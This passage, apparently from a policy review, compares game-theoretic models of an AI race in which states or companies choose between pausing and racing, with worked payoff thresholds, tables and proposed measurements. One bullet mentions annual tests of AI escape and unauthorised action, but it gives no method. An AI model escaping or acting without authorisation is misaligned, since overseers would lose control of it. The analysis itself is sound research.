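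Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. Here σ is technological uncertainty, and the higher it is, the less a state gains from speed. If s is 0.85 and σ is 0.15, B is 1. For equal rivals, racing then raises the chance of winning from 50% to 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%.

Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on how bad a catastrophe would be (C). In a race where the winner gets everything (W = 1), each state can expect 0.5 if both pause. A state that races alone can expect 0.73 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.62 − 0.11C. The two payoffs are equal when C is about 1.11, so a state holds back if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than 1.11 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

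Pausing is harder to justify if the rival is already racing. Joining the race is then worth 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing about 0.27 − 0.11C, so pausing is better only if C is above about 3.87. When C is between 1.11 and 3.87, each state does best by copying the other. These two thresholds divide the values of C into three ranges much like Fudenberg and Koh's three regions, although the two models have little else in common.

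The same formulas show how the thresholds for equal rivals depend on the prize and on uncertainty:

| W | σ | Chance of winning by racing alone | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 82% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 73% | 1.11 | 3.87 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 68% | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 73% | 0.47 | 2.41 |

Unequal rivals may make different choices. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both states made the same choice. With W = 1 and σ = 0.15, the leader pauses even against a racing rival if C is above about 1.62. The other state can raise its chance of winning from 27% to 50% by racing alone, and does so unless C is above about 2.08. Between those values, the only stable outcome is that the leader pauses and its rival races. American officials fear this outcome if the United States slows down first.

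Anyone who took human extinction seriously would probably put C far above 3.87. But decisions depend on what leaders believe, and a president who considers the warnings a hoax is acting as though C were close to zero. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and new safety institutes. Most of this evidence predates Trump's return to office, so it is a poor guide to American policy in 2026.

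The model also makes pausing more attractive than a permanent ban would be, because a state that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. Under a permanent ban, neither state would get safe superintelligence.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | Players | Effect of a worse shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two companies | Makes pacing possible, then rules out constant racing |
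| Gan | Usually three companies | Slows each company, but not to the pace of a common rule |
| Abraham and colleagues | Two equal players | Makes cooperation stable |
| Tan | Two states | Does not delay deployment |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Makes a joint pause stable, then the only outcome |

In all of these models except Tan's, restraint makes a catastrophe less likely, so a greater danger is a reason to slow down. In Tan's model, the state cannot prevent the catastrophe by waiting. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether rivals still have time to respond to each other.

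In the models of Gan, Tan, and Roussel and colleagues, a smaller prize for winning encourages restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fiercer rivalry can also encourage restraint. If each firm's progress hurts the other more, a joint race is less profitable for both, and pacing becomes possible at a lower level of danger, as long as each firm can immediately see what the other is doing.

The models also differ on what happens when rivals can watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that openness about internal progress supports pacing. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early race but cause a sprint at the end, when the trailing state sees that it is about to lose. In practice, monitoring may give no clear answer. Rendall and colleagues warn that the two sides could judge the balance of power differently and both believe they have a good chance of winning.

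More competitors generally make restraint harder. In Gan's calibrated cases, risk rises with the number of laboratories, and Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to become harder as more states join the race. None of these models combines competition between companies with competition between states, although an American company has to consider both its domestic rivals and China, and a government has to restrain several companies at once.

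### What could be measured

Some of the disputed quantities could be measured from records that companies already keep:

- **The disclosure lag.** Evaluators could record when a model first reached a given score inside a company and when rivals learned of it.
- **The use of compute.** Auditors could report how much goes to capability research, safety research and customers. They would need a common rule for work that serves more than one purpose.
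- **The value of a lead.** Gan's κ implies that a seven-week lead, the median on Epoch AI's index, raises one of three equal laboratories' chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 36%. Sales records could show whether customers respond more strongly than that, and whether they stay after a rival catches up.
- **Rivals' responses.** Researchers could check whether OpenAI and Google changed their training plans after Anthropic disclosed its postponement. They would have to allow for the companies' own security problems, which also caused delays.
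- **The speed of safety research.** Evaluators could repeat the same tests of escape and unauthorised action each year, at a fixed level of capability, and see how quickly failures became rarer.

The probability of a catastrophe is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe how often takeoffs end in disaster. Tests can reveal particular dangers, but the overall probability will remain a judgement. Leaders could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race, because that is partly a question of values.
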